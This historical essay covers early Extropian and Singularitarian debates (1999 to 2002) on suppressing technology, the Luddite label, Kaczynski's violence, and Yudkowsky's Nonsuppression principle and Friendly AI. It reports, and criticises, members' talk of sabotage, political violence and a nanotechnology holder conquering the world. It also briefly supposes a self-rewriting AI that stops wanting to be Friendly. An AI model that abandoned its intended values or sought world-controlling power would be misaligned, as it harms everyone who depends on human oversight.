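# Early Singularity-movement debates on opposing technology, the Luddite label and the use of force (1999 to 2002, and since)

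## The people, the mailing lists and the Luddites they had in mind

Around the year 2000, a small group of technology enthusiasts, most of them American, argued by e-mail about whether anyone ought to oppose a technology that might end humanity. They were transhumanists, who held that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Many of them also expected a Singularity, the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which prediction breaks down. They disagreed about whether anyone could hold a technology back, what harm delay would do, and whether a danger of that size could ever justify bans, sabotage or killing. They habitually called their opponents Luddites, and some of those opponents objected to the word.

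The audience was tiny, but some participants later became influential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was twenty in early 2000 and opposed suppressing any technology, has since become one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development.

### The Extropians

Most of the arguing took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a largely libertarian circle around the philosopher Max More. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, started the magazine *Extropy* with "T. O. Morrow", whom The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* identifies as the lawyer Tom Bell. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several of the members, writes in his critical portrait *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the first issue came out in 1988 in 50 copies. The group started its e-mail list in 1991, held its first conference in 1994 and launched a website in 1996, which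 soon absorbed the paper magazine.

The Extropy Institute was small. Two graduate students with no money had started it, More recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter. Jim McClellan visited for the *Observer* and reported in *The Tomorrow People* (1995) that it had an office upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the mailing list. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers, so most of its readers presumably never joined the institute. The mailing list was busy, with 1,633 messages in the *Extropians* archive index for August 2000.

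Goertzel reports that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, and that their doctrine explicitly ruled out socialist Extropians. *The Politics of Transhumanism* reproduces their principles, which include "spontaneous order", meaning decentralised and voluntary coordination. More told McClellan that private ownership of the oceans and the air would deal with pollution, and that environmental campaigners often exaggerated visions of doom on purpose. A proposal to ban a dangerous technology was therefore at a disadvantage on this list, because it needed a government to enforce it and sounded like something environmentalists would say.

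Not everyone agreed that the aim should be to protect human survival. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero to many Extropians, told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that the social effects of robots were largely irrelevant, because people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thinks Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and contrasts his view with More's picture of a benevolent superman. But Goertzel also calls the contradiction between the two views the movement's core weakness.

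### Yudkowsky and the Singularitarians

Yudkowsky came out of this circle but didn't find it serious enough. In February 1998 he wrote in *Re: Skeptics Take on the Extropian Concept* (Yudkowsky 1998) that he valued Extropian culture only as a means to the Singularity, because it brought good publicity, recruits and moral support for researchers. He considered its discussions of sex and fashion useless. He had left the list, he explained, because there were "more efficient paths" for anyone willing to give a whole life to the work. He also mentioned that he now owned a T-shirt reading "Singularity 2005". By June 1999 he was posting there again, with a signature that included "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

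He used the word Singularitarian for someone who works to bring about the Singularity rather than merely expecting it. Discussions on his Singularitarian mailing list led, in Goertzel's account, to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a note later added to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) dates the institute's creation to July 2000 and concedes that much of the plan was already obsolete, including the idea of developing the AI in the open.

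Extropians and Singularitarians overlapped heavily, and Yudkowsky shared the libertarian suspicion of government, which Goertzel traces partly to a childhood in which well-meaning adults harmed him. But an Extropian might care most about life extension, space or smart drugs, and could regard a ban on AI as one bad law among many, while a Singularitarian expected a smarter-than-human mind to deliver all of these things.

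### The technologies in dispute

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known account of the Singularity in 1993, and unpredictability is central to it. The programmer Hal Finney explained the reasoning during a debate on the list, preserved in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998): if posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects, then trying to work out what posthumans will do is hopeless. Others used the word more loosely. Ray Kurzweil, for example, mostly uses it to mean accelerating technical change, a curve that people can extrapolate.

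Yudkowsky planned to reach the Singularity through self-improving AI. Under his "seed AI" plan, programmers would write a moderately intelligent program that could modify its own code. The program would make itself somewhat smarter, which would make it better at the next round of modification, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good had described the general idea in 1965, when he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make.

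Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology for building machines atom by atom, including machines that copy themselves. K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Grey goo is a hypothetical accident in which self-copying machines escape control and consume the living world as raw material.

People on the list closely linked these two technologies, since each could speed up the other. When the chemist Eugene Leitl described the Singularity as a sea of turmoil that people might not survive, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, replied that it would happen too quickly for turmoil. Given a planetary computer network, some seed AI code and a poorly secured laboratory at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, he wrote, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". He offered this as a hope, but anyone who doubted that the resulting mind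 would be kind could read it as a description of everyone dying before a government could step in.

Yudkowsky called the remedy Friendly AI, meaning an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay that way while it rewrites itself. *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length treatment of the idea, appeared in 2001 with a glossary of more than forty pages and endorsements from Goertzel and Drexler.

Yudkowsky also gave the lists a scale for rating people, the "future shock levels". It runs from 0, for those at ease with the technology they already have, to 4, for those who can contemplate the Singularity. *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, from the nanotechnology group Foresight Institute, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". People soon began quoting their level to show what excited them. In October 2000, Yudkowsky's *Re: META: How many Transhumanist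 Moms and Dads?* reminded them that he had meant the scale to measure what no longer shocked a person. He joked that this put New Agers at about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them. The scale made it easy to dismiss an objection to a technology as a low tolerance for novelty instead of answering it.

### The Luddites of 1811 to 1816

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines during the hard last years of the Napoleonic Wars and just after. They claimed to follow a mythical General Ned Ludd. They smashed knitting frames in the Midlands, frames for shearing finished cloth in Yorkshire, and power looms in Lancashire.

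Historians disagree about why the Luddites attacked machines. A review in American Scientist describes two readings. One is that they objected to the machines themselves. The other is that they were a labour movement. Cloth workers had fallen from prosperity to near starvation, the law forbade strikes and collective bargaining, and the frames were the mill owners' most visible and vulnerable property. Theodore Roszak gives the second reading some support in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, his foreword to a neo-Luddite collection, where he says the Luddites never harmed the person or property of an owner who negotiated. Roszak is a partisan, but he concedes, against his own side's interest, that the Luddites of 1811 would probably have settled for a living wage and some job security.

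Parliament responded by making frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent soldiers, 14,000 of them according to Monika Bauerlein's *The Luddites are Back* (1996). The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Roszak counts that murder as the movement's only killing.

The Luddites had no doctrine. Books & Culture describes the machine-breaking as local and populist, with no national organisation behind it, although the government assumed there was one. Perhaps a thousand people gathered at Stockport on 15 April 1812 and planned a more formal congress, which never happened. The Luddites were defending a trade, and they expressed nothing like a fear for the human species.

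### The neo-Luddites

For about 180 years, "Luddite" was an uncommon word for someone with an irrational and violent fear of machines. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning adopted it with pride in her *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, which describes the Luddites as thoughtful defenders of an older, decentralised way of life against laissez-faire capitalism. She came to the comparison through people injured by modern technologies. Kirkpatrick Sale writes in *The Neo-Luddites* that she placed them in the Luddite tradition because they had come to see their injuries as symptoms of a whole system gone wrong.

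The Los Angeles Times' *Stop the World* (1992) reported on a growing group of sceptics, with Jerry Mander as the dean of the movement. In January 1995 Sale took a sledgehammer to a computer on a stage. Bauerlein observes that no police came. In April 1996 a "Second Luddite Congress" met in Barnesville, Ohio. Joshua Glenn writes in *Beardless in Barnesville* (1996) that he went with low expectations, because the neo-Luddites he had met were either jet-setting intellectuals with laptops or people who could not work their digital watches.

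Roszak admits to some of this. He writes that neo-Luddites are mainly academics and writers, and he counts himself among those who flew to the conferences on a 747 and typed their critiques on word processors. Surgery had also saved his life. His programme was to "scale down, slow down, decentralize, democratize". It opposed corporate power, pollution and the loss of work, mostly through persuasion.

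The Turning Point Project, which bought a series of full-page advertisements in *The New York Times* in 1999 and 2000, was the group that worried the Extropians most. In *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again*, Yudkowsky (2000) said it was apparently the first anti-technology organisation aimed specifically at the Singularity, since it opposed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI together. He could not decide whether technologists should now work quietly or make all the noise they liked because the Luddites had already noticed them. He doubted the campaign would be decisive, because he expected neither Congress nor the public to react strongly to AI or nanotechnology before there was a product or at least a laboratory demonstration.

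Greg Burch, a lawyer and vice president of the Extropy Institute, was more troubled by it. Ross Finlayson's *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again* (2000) quotes a message in which Burch traced many of the project's staff to Jeremy Rifkin, the campaigner against genetic engineering who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends. Burch wrote that the opponents of science were much better organised than its friends, and that a backlash could upset the timelines that everyone on the list had come to regard as more or less inevitable.

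### Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, lived alone in a Montana cabin. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs, most of which he mailed to scientists and people in technology businesses. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Ole Martin Moen, 2018) gives these figures, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaczynski Trial Ended Before Questions Could Be Answered* puts the injured at 28. In 1995 Kaczynski demanded that newspapers print his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The Washington Post published it that September, at the request of the Attorney General and the FBI and with the agreement of The New York Times.

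His brother David and David's wife recognised the style and the philosophy. They went to the FBI knowing that he might face execution, as MPR News' *Being the Unabomber's brother* (2006) recounts. Police arrested Kaczynski on 3 April 1996. He pleaded guilty in January 1998. On 4 May he received four life sentences, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. He died in custody in June 2023.

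The manifesto's premise is that people need to struggle towards real goals, and that industrial life leaves them only substitutes, including scientific research. Kaczynski thought piecemeal reform was impossible because each new technology looks harmless or helpful when it arrives. Few people would refuse a genetic technique that ends a hereditary disease, for example, but enough such techniques together would turn human beings into engineered products. He expected that intelligent machines would soon either wipe people out or keep them like domestic animals. He concluded that revolutionaries should destroy factories, burn technical books and return humanity to small-scale technology, and he accepted the suffering and death this would bring.

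Moen finds the values behind Kaczynski's argument indefensible. Kaczynski counts almost none of the benefits of technology, and he says "primitive man" could bear disease stoically but allows modern people no such consolation. Moen does accept two of his factual claims, that no one can foresee the effects of a major technology and that groups that hold back lose ground to groups that do not. Many Extropians would have agreed with both. They also shared his forecast of intelligent machines, which made him awkward for them.

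Most of their reactions when the manifesto appeared cannot be recovered. The early list was for paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts elsewhere, and Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky in June 1999 that nobody had archived its first years. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. One early response survives because its author sent it to the Cypherpunks, a list devoted to cryptography. The day after publication, Ray Cromwell (1995), in *Re: WWW: Unabomber Manifesto*, dismissed the text as "tripe" that had not been worth three deaths. He argued that cryptography was a counterexample to the claim that technology must keep removing freedoms, and that the Extropians had answered nearly all the arguments about large-scale technology years before.

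The surviving posts from the next few years show much hostility to anti-technology writers and little interest in Kaczynski's reasoning. In December 1996, eight months after Kaczynski's arrest, Mark Crosby (1996) wrote about Sale and Rifkin in *RE: FYI: MEDIA & Greenpeace* without mentioning him. Crosby called such people "Green Fascists" and feared that they would join with religious fundamentalists to prohibit further technical progress. Anders Sandberg, whom he quoted, was calmer and thought Sale's case was centrally about values, whether people want to live in a natural world or a technological one. By September 1998 the word "Luddite" had lost most of its meaning, and Mike Lorrey could describe most living historians as "of the luddite/crunchy/left persuasion", in a message quoted by Robin Hanson (1998) in *Re: The Problem with Futurism*.

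Some of the fear was for personal safety. When Geoff Smith wrote in December 1997 that the rise of "violent luddites" should disturb Extropians, More (1997), in *Re: When was the last time an extropian post changed your life?*, replied that he already took care with unknown packages. He said there could easily be more than one Unabomber, and that growing numbers of people hated him and other outspoken Extropians. He offered to tighten the rules on sharing members' details. The list took up the ethics of political violence against technologists with this threat in the background.

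### The disputes in order of date

- **30 August 1999.** Yudkowsky and Leitl disagreed over whether the Singularity would be a long upheaval or a sudden event.
- **March 2000.** Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for humanity to give up certain dangerous technologies, and quoted Kaczynski in doing so. On 14 March Finney (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, argued that on Joy's premises one could consider bombing campaigns like Kaczynski's completely justified. He was drawing out what he took Joy's fears to imply.
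- **June 2000.** A poster signing as altamira (2000) answered a member who held that anti-technology views, if followed with courage to their conclusion, lead inevitably to violence.
- **August and September 2000.** The list discussed the Turning Point Project and Rifkin's call for a worldwide moratorium on genetically modified organisms.
- **Also in 2000.** Members argued over whether the danger from AI could justify destroying the laboratories that were building it.
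- **28 February 2001.** More forwarded an article on the neo-Luddites as a warning to organise. Finney (2001), in *Re: ENTROPIAN ALERT!*, confessed to an odd feeling of gratitude: after years of general disbelief, here was a group that took the forecasts seriously, even if it hated them.
- **July 2002.** After a new essay by Kaczynski appeared in the magazine *Green Anarchy*, Lorrey called him the patron saint of the Luddites and predicted more terrorism. Newstrom suspected that a growing movement had revived interest in Kaczynski, and not the other way round. Sandberg (2002), in *Re: Unabomber's new anti-civilization essay in Green Anarchy*, allowed that he "articulates their ideas clearly".

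## Yudkowsky's case against suppressing any technology

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, and he refused to do anything to stop it. In March Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted his forecast that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving, that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He therefore expected the war about five years before the AI that he hoped would save everyone. In August Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, wrote that he expected weapons made of self-copying machines three months after the first working nanotechnology, and shields against accidental grey goo after a year. He expected that there would never be a shield against goo designed by a military.

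Yudkowsky developed a principle against slowing nanotechnology down, which he called Nonsuppression, even though those beliefs gave him an obvious reason to slow it. He worked out much of the principle in arguments with den Otter, a regular on the Extropians list who thought AI was more dangerous than nanotechnology. Den Otter wanted to become superintelligent himself by uploading, or copying his mind into a computer.

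In July 1999 den Otter called the plan to build AI first "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the Singularity. In August den Otter told him that the race was far too important for good sportsmanship. Yudkowsky answered that maybe it was too important to do without good sportsmanship. He imagined assassinating his role model, whom he did not name. He argued that this would anger everyone who might have helped him, remove the one person with enough caution and influence to limit the damage, and invite attacks on AI researchers in return. He did not think "a deathmatch among transhumanists" would improve anyone's chances. He also argued that he could stop only the people who listened to him, who were probably the least bad people to have the technology.

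### The thread of September 1999

On 1 September, Edwin Evans (1999) asked in *Re: Fears of Nanotech* whether it was too late for a ban. He feared individuals more than governments, since some governments had been able to destroy the world for years and had not done it. He also doubted that "active shields", networks of defensive nanomachines, could ever be safe, because a shield would be like very complex distributed software and a single serious bug would kill everybody. He would not object if governments banned assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, or even the sale of atomic force microscopes. He thought a ban might well postpone the danger, because the work took a lot of money and organisation, and that regulation would only get harder with time.

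In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered by pasting a second text under Evans's. It came from the website of the "Transtopians", whose author he correctly guessed to be den Otter. Den Otter had written that conscious AI was one of the biggest liabilities, and that people should monitor the field extra carefully and see it "curbed if necessary". The contrast between the two texts illustrated Yudkowsky's point, since Evans wanted to steer away from nanotechnology and towards AI, while den Otter wanted roughly the reverse.

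Yudkowsky thought the two camps might be so busy sabotaging each other that goo or an insane superintelligence killed everyone. Or bans might work only where they could be enforced, so that Iraq got nanotechnology before the United States did and AI projects had to work in secret, where the public could not supervise them or correct their errors. He suggested that Nonsuppression, "or non-initiation of suppression, at least", might become a Singularitarian principle. He was not yet sure, and wrote that he was "still running the numbers" and did not trust his own idealism.

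Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, thought this defeatist. He argued that curbing a technology did not have to mean a government ban, and that the American military would never drop its own research because of a civilian ban. Frightening the public would more likely make projects tighten their security, which would gain time. As a counterexample, he said that suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, and that without it "we probably wouldn't be here right now". He answered Yudkowsky's worry that a law against one technology would catch the others by saying that people could break or evade laws. Yudkowsky asked whether den Otter imagined he could evade nanotechnology laws more easily than Yudkowsky could evade AI laws.

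### Four reasons

Yudkowsky (2000) made the suggestion a principle, which he called Nonsuppression, in *The Singularitarian Principles*. The document is dated 1 January 2000, and he revised it in April 2001. Nonsuppression is one of its "descriptive" principles, which a person could reject and still be a Singularitarian. He conceded that the movement inherited its hostility to suppression from libertarian science fiction and from engineering, and that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument". He then gave four reasons for opposing suppression.

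One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky wrote that for any person who loves technology A and hates technology B, there is probably another who loves B and hates A. By "loves" he meant "believes is desirable", and by "hates" he meant "believes will destroy the world". The table applies the game to two equally strong camps, one working on AI and the other on nanotechnology, each of which can leave the other's work alone or try to suppress it. The numbers are each camp's chance, in per cent, of getting a future it would accept, with the nanotechnology camp's first. They are illustrative, since Yudkowsky gave none.

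| | AI camp leaves nanotechnology alone | AI camp tries to suppress nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| **Nanotechnology camp leaves AI alone** | 30, 30 | 10, 40 |
| **Nanotechnology camp tries to suppress AI** | 40, 10 | 15, 15 |

If the AI camp holds back, the nanotechnology camp gets 30 by holding back too and 40 by attacking. If the AI camp attacks, the nanotechnology camp gets 10 by holding back and 15 by attacking. The nanotechnology camp does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for the AI camp, so both attack and get 15 each, when they could have had 30 each by holding back. The 15 is low because, in Yudkowsky's view, transhumanists who fight each other leave matters to organisations with less foresight.

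A principle alone won't make the players cooperate, because each still gains by breaking it. A threat of retaliation can help. Yudkowsky had threatened in September that if the Transtopians got AI regulated, he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. It works best when the same players meet repeatedly, which is a problem here because they expect one of the two technologies to leave no further rounds.

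The table also assumes that both camps prefer mutual restraint to mutual sabotage, and den Otter did not. He wrote on 2 September that sabotage would probably get everyone killed, but so would "letting you do your AI thing". If his 30 were a 10, he would do better under mutual sabotage than under mutual restraint, so he would have no reason to accept a truce. The argument works on people who think the other side's technology is dangerous but survivable, but not on those who "hate" the technology in the sense Yudkowsky had defined.

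His pragmatic reason was that if the Western democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorist groups would develop it instead. "When ultratechnology is outlawed, only outlaws will have ultratechnology", he wrote, adapting the gun lobby's slogan. He gave the historical example of the atomic bomb, arguing that a refusal to build it could have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. The example works poorly for Hitler, since Germany surrendered two months before the first American test, and better for Stalin, who had a bomb by 1949.

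This reason is stronger the more easily an outlaw can do the work. On 2 September Robert Bradbury pointed out in the same thread that uranium mines, separation plants and rocket launchers are large, expensive and hard to hide, while biotechnology and nanotechnology need little space or material and get cheaper every year. He had heard that a couple of scientists in Moscow had assembled an atomic force microscope at the height of Russia's financial collapse. That supports Yudkowsky, though a microscope is much easier to build than an assembler, and Evans had claimed only that a ban could postpone the danger. Postponement can be worthwhile even if outlaws eventually succeed, but Yudkowsky thought it was not. He wrote that sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so people could choose only which came first. He thought delay would leave that choice unchanged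 while people then alive died of old age. He cited almost nothing from the actual record of bans.

He called the third reason "Don't drop a match in a fireworks factory". He argued that fear of one technology would spread to the rest. A member of Congress who looked into nanotechnology would soon read about AI, brain implants and the altering of nerve cells, and want to regulate them too: "Push for the Nanotechnology Safety Act and you'll get the Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill." (In September he had called the first bill the Nanotechnology Suppression Act.) He considered "future panic" the single greatest danger. His prediction that fear would spread was reasonable, and the Turning Point Project's joint campaign against these technologies soon gave it some support. But those campaigners had connected the technologies without help from quarrelling transhumanists, so it is doubtful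 that the transhumanists' silence could have protected much. This reason can also persuade only someone who wants at least one of the technologies, because a person who fears them all would prefer the comprehensive bill.

Yudkowsky's last reason was ethical. Ethics, he wrote, "has its roots in uncertainty". He argued that people say the end does not justify the means because the end so often fails to arrive, or turns out worthless to those it was supposed to help, and that human beings, with their evolved emotions, should not trust themselves without safeguards. He compared suppressing technologies to navigate the future to trying "to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He could not presume to know better than the transhumanists developing the dangerous technologies, and for all he knew, AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology research would provide.

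This is the most attractive of the four and also the easiest to reverse. Someone too fallible to stop a laboratory is presumably also too fallible to build a mind that will remake the world, and a mistake in building it may be impossible to correct. Yudkowsky needed some reason why self-distrust should restrain people who want to stop a technology more than people who want to build it. The libertarian answer is that stopping others requires coercion and building something does not. That answer is weaker than usual here, because a Singularity would also be imposed on the rest of humanity without its consent.

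### The exceptions, and conquering the world

Nonsuppression had limits. Yudkowsky was "fully in favor" of suppressing the proliferation of a dangerous technology once it existed. He considered any project that deliberately moved against a person or that person's technology "fair game for direct opposition", just as the anarcho-capitalist rule against starting violence permits self-defence. He defined suppression as coercion, or some other attempt to crush a competitor rather than convert him, so talking someone out of his research was allowed.

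Yudkowsky began the thread with a flat rule that trying to suppress a dangerous technology only does more damage. After den Otter raised nuclear weapons as a counterexample, Yudkowsky narrowed the rule to the creation of a technology, meaning research and development, and made an exception for proliferation. Once Zyvex had nanotechnology, he wrote, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could get it. He thought the same should have happened with nuclear weapons. He argued that if the good guys declined to conquer the world each time a powerful new weapon appeared, a bad guy would sooner or later get to one first. His only regret was that Zyvex probably lacked the resources.

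A poster who signed himself Mark (mark@unicorn.com) and worked for a chip company wrote that "all these control freaks and their desire to take over the world" scared him most about the future, and he named Yudkowsky and den Otter as the most obvious examples on the list. He also called it "blatantly absurd" to think that nanotechnological death machines would surround everyone within days of the first breakthrough. Building hardware at that scale was hard enough, he argued, and software was so far behind that applications were only just beginning to use features that had been in his employer's chips for years. He thought that fear had made Yudkowsky willing to destroy the Earth in a nanotechnology war in order to prevent one.

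"That's pretty much the idea", Yudkowsky replied. He wanted AI, no nanotechnology at all, and no power for himself except the power to stop others from using nanotechnology. He argued that libertarians can let everyone keep the means of violence because an aggressor's neighbours can unite against him. That arrangement is stable only as long as the neighbours survive the first attack, and with nanotechnology the first person to use force might wipe out everyone else. He concluded that whoever gets nanotechnology first has a duty to stop its spread "by any means necessary", because otherwise it will spread until it reaches somebody willing to hold the world hostage.

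In September 1999 Yudkowsky was recommending a conquest that he did not expect anyone to be able to carry out. He agreed with Mark about the state of software, and this made him more pessimistic. If development was slow, nobody would have a decisive lead, and the best he could hope for was that a few people would leave the planet in time and finish a seed AI "in sealed globes orbiting the ashes of Earth".

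Den Otter explained that it would have failed in 1945 because the United States was not far enough ahead of the Soviet Union and had used up its bombs on Japan. The Soviets would have fought as they had fought the Nazis, and their huge, experienced armies could have held out until they had bombs of their own. The American and European publics would not have tolerated an attack on a country that was still officially an ally. Even a victory would have turned out badly, because unchecked power would have made the United States a nasty dictatorship, with "Vietnam on a global scale" and eventually nuclear strikes on local uprisings. He wrote that setting up a stable empire was "a rather different ballgame" from destroying the world, which was relatively easy. Den Otter perhaps understated the American lead, which turned out to be four years, but his political points don't depend on it.

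A person can consistently hold both Nonsuppression and the view that Zyvex should conquer the world if Nonsuppression is a claim about what works. Before a technology exists, its opponents can stop only the people within their reach, who tend to be the more responsible ones. Once it exists, the first holder may be strong enough to stop everybody. Yudkowsky's remark in August that he could only stop those he could influence fits this reading well.

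The conquest conflicts with Yudkowsky's ethical reason for opposing bans, since someone who can't trust himself to ban a line of research can hardly trust himself, or the management of Zyvex, to rule the planet. The line between creation and proliferation is also less clear than he needed it to be. Washington saw the Soviet bomb as proliferation, but for Moscow it was research and development. Once one party has a technology, every other laboratory's work on it counts as proliferation, so the exception covers most of the research that the rule protected. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky kept the exception, with nuclear weapons as his example, but left out the conquest.

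### Den Otter's case

Den Otter drew a simpler conclusion from the same facts. Nanotechnology and AI would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, so the best way to prevent proliferation was "to hold back the technology for as long as possible". This is a serious answer to Yudkowsky's distinction, because if nobody can stop a technology from spreading once it exists, permission to stop it is of little use, and the time to act is before anyone builds it.

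Den Otter said in the same message that he was not all that interested in stopping any technology, even AI, and would rather keep up with developments and encourage the good ones. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes a March 2000 message in which he wrote that stopping progress was neither possible, "unless you nuke everything to hell", nor desirable, since everyone was still under a natural death sentence. He wanted to live, and he had explained a year earlier that any superintelligence other than himself was an unacceptable threat, because a human being could not predict it and would be completely at its mercy. He argued that a rational person would therefore delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself".

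On the list, Mike Lorrey objected that somebody has to upload first, so by this reasoning nobody ever would. Den Otter proposed a group whose members would pool their money and talent and all upload at the same time. He rejected Lorrey's alternative of screening candidates for good character, arguing that dangerous people could fool a lie detector or bribe the investigators, and that even a sincere altruist might change beyond recognition after the upload.

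Yudkowsky thought the plan was hopeless, since nobody could synchronise a thousand uploads before a nanotechnology war or an AI made it irrelevant. He also thought den Otter was prejudiced, because if a human mind could serve the group's purpose, so could an AI designed for it. He proposed a "Sysop", a single superintelligence that would let everyone upload and stop them from harming each other. He put the odds of personal survival at about 30 per cent with AI, against 0.1 per cent for one member of a thousand-person group in which only one could win. When den Otter asked where the 30 per cent came from, Yudkowsky admitted he had pulled it "out of thin air". Den Otter agreed that humans could not be trusted either, but did not see that as a reason to prefer an evolving machine. If someone had to build a Sysop, he wanted between three and ten of them, voting on each decision like the redundant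 computers in the Space Shuttle. He compared building superintelligent AI to inviting aliens to the planet, and couldn't help feeling that it was a very big mistake.

Den Otter mostly proposed to dissuade individual scientists. He pointed out that many of those who built the atomic bomb later regretted it, and argued that AI might leave no chance for regret, so researchers had to understand beforehand what they were dealing with. In March 2000 he added that outlawing "never stopped anything". Concerned private people could instead contact the leading AI scientists and their funders to explain what might follow. Yudkowsky's definition of suppression allowed all of this, though neither man seems to have noticed.

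He went further in September, writing that some people, among them "suicidal nihilists or hopelessly naive technophiles", would be immune to "even the harshest psychological warfare" and "might require more drastic measures". He added that killing them "may not be necessary", as that would be rather barbaric, and that a blast from the "Zombie Gun (TM)" would do just fine. This was plainly partly a joke, but he never said what the measures would be if the gun wasn't serious, and "may not be necessary" is weak assurance for a man trying to build an AI.

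### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

Yudkowsky set out his policy views most fully in the sixth chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By then Joy's article had appeared in *Wired*, and the opponents Yudkowsky had in mind were no longer fellow transhumanists. The chapter does not use the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky took the danger of AI seriously, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of eleven ways intelligent life might end suddenly, in which badly programmed superintelligence was the fourth most likely. But he complained that people run from such risks without looking where they are going. He imagined someone choosing between a definite 20 per cent risk of extinction and a plan with an alleged 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. The second plan can feel better because it offers a hope of complete safety,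 but its overall risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent.

He thought trying to halt AI was a plan of that sort, mainly because of computing power. More computing power lets less clever people build an AI, but it doesn't make a workable theory of Friendliness easier to invent. He hoped that early on, anyone brilliant enough to build an AI should also be brilliant enough to make it safe. As computers improve, building an AI comes to take less brilliance than making it safe, until any good hacker can build one and finally one might arise by accident. He therefore thought the safest time to build a Friendly AI was soon after computers first allowed it. A policy that slowed AI research while chips kept improving would let that time pass.

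Yudkowsky did not want Congress to pass even his own book into law. He expected legislators and committees to choose whatever rules sounded most plausible, and in his experience every such proposal was for some "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" restraint, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought such restraints were useless against a mind that rewrites itself: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Inspectors could check a nanotechnology guideline, such as a rule that a self-copying device must encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it, but they could not check whether programmers had avoided rationalising when they taught an AI its values. He compared a law requiring this to one requiring modular code, which would get from a bad programmer only code that looked modular. He doubted that any law could both be verifiable by a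 court and guarantee a Friendly AI.

His point about verification is strong, but the other support for his position is much weaker. He wrote that Friendliness tended to be ensured without regulation because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and he preferred to rely on that rather than on a committee of "elderly but distinguished scientists". He conceded that a review board could do some good without being wiser than the best researchers, so long as one of the leading projects was even less competent than the board. But his own account of computing power, a few pages earlier, implies that brilliance will matter less every year, and he allowed that differences in funding might come to matter more. If they did, the leading project could simply be the richest, and his reason for trusting it would no longer hold. He later reversed his position entirely, and in *Only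 Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he calls for a law and a treaty to halt the escalation of AI.

On relinquishment, Yudkowsky first distinguished between two aims. With cloning or genetically modified food, opponents want to keep a technology from becoming common enough to change society. He found that "at least vaguely plausible", since a backlash might keep human cloning rare, secretive and expensive. With AI and nanotechnology, which he called "catalytic", opponents must ensure that no party ever develops them even once, and he could see no possible way to do that. Joy had written throughout that "we" must give these technologies up, and Yudkowsky replied that "we" in this sense did not exist. He argued that a humanity united enough to forgo AI would find it easier to end world hunger. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep improving and bring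 it within reach of non-compliant nations, then of factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who proposed halting computers too should first try to get the whole planet to relinquish nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test case.

Yudkowsky also expected that a failed attempt at suppression would do harm. He thought advocates of relinquishment would not plan for failure, because the idea appealed to them as a way to avoid thinking about it. A ban would drive AI projects out of public view, stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendliness, and give the lead to people less likely to have heard of it. This extends the argument about rogue states in the *Principles*. In 2000 he worried about who would hold the technology, and in 2001 he also worried about whether they would know how to make it safe. The second concern depends on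 the theory of Friendliness being sound, and at the time that theory consisted largely of his own book.

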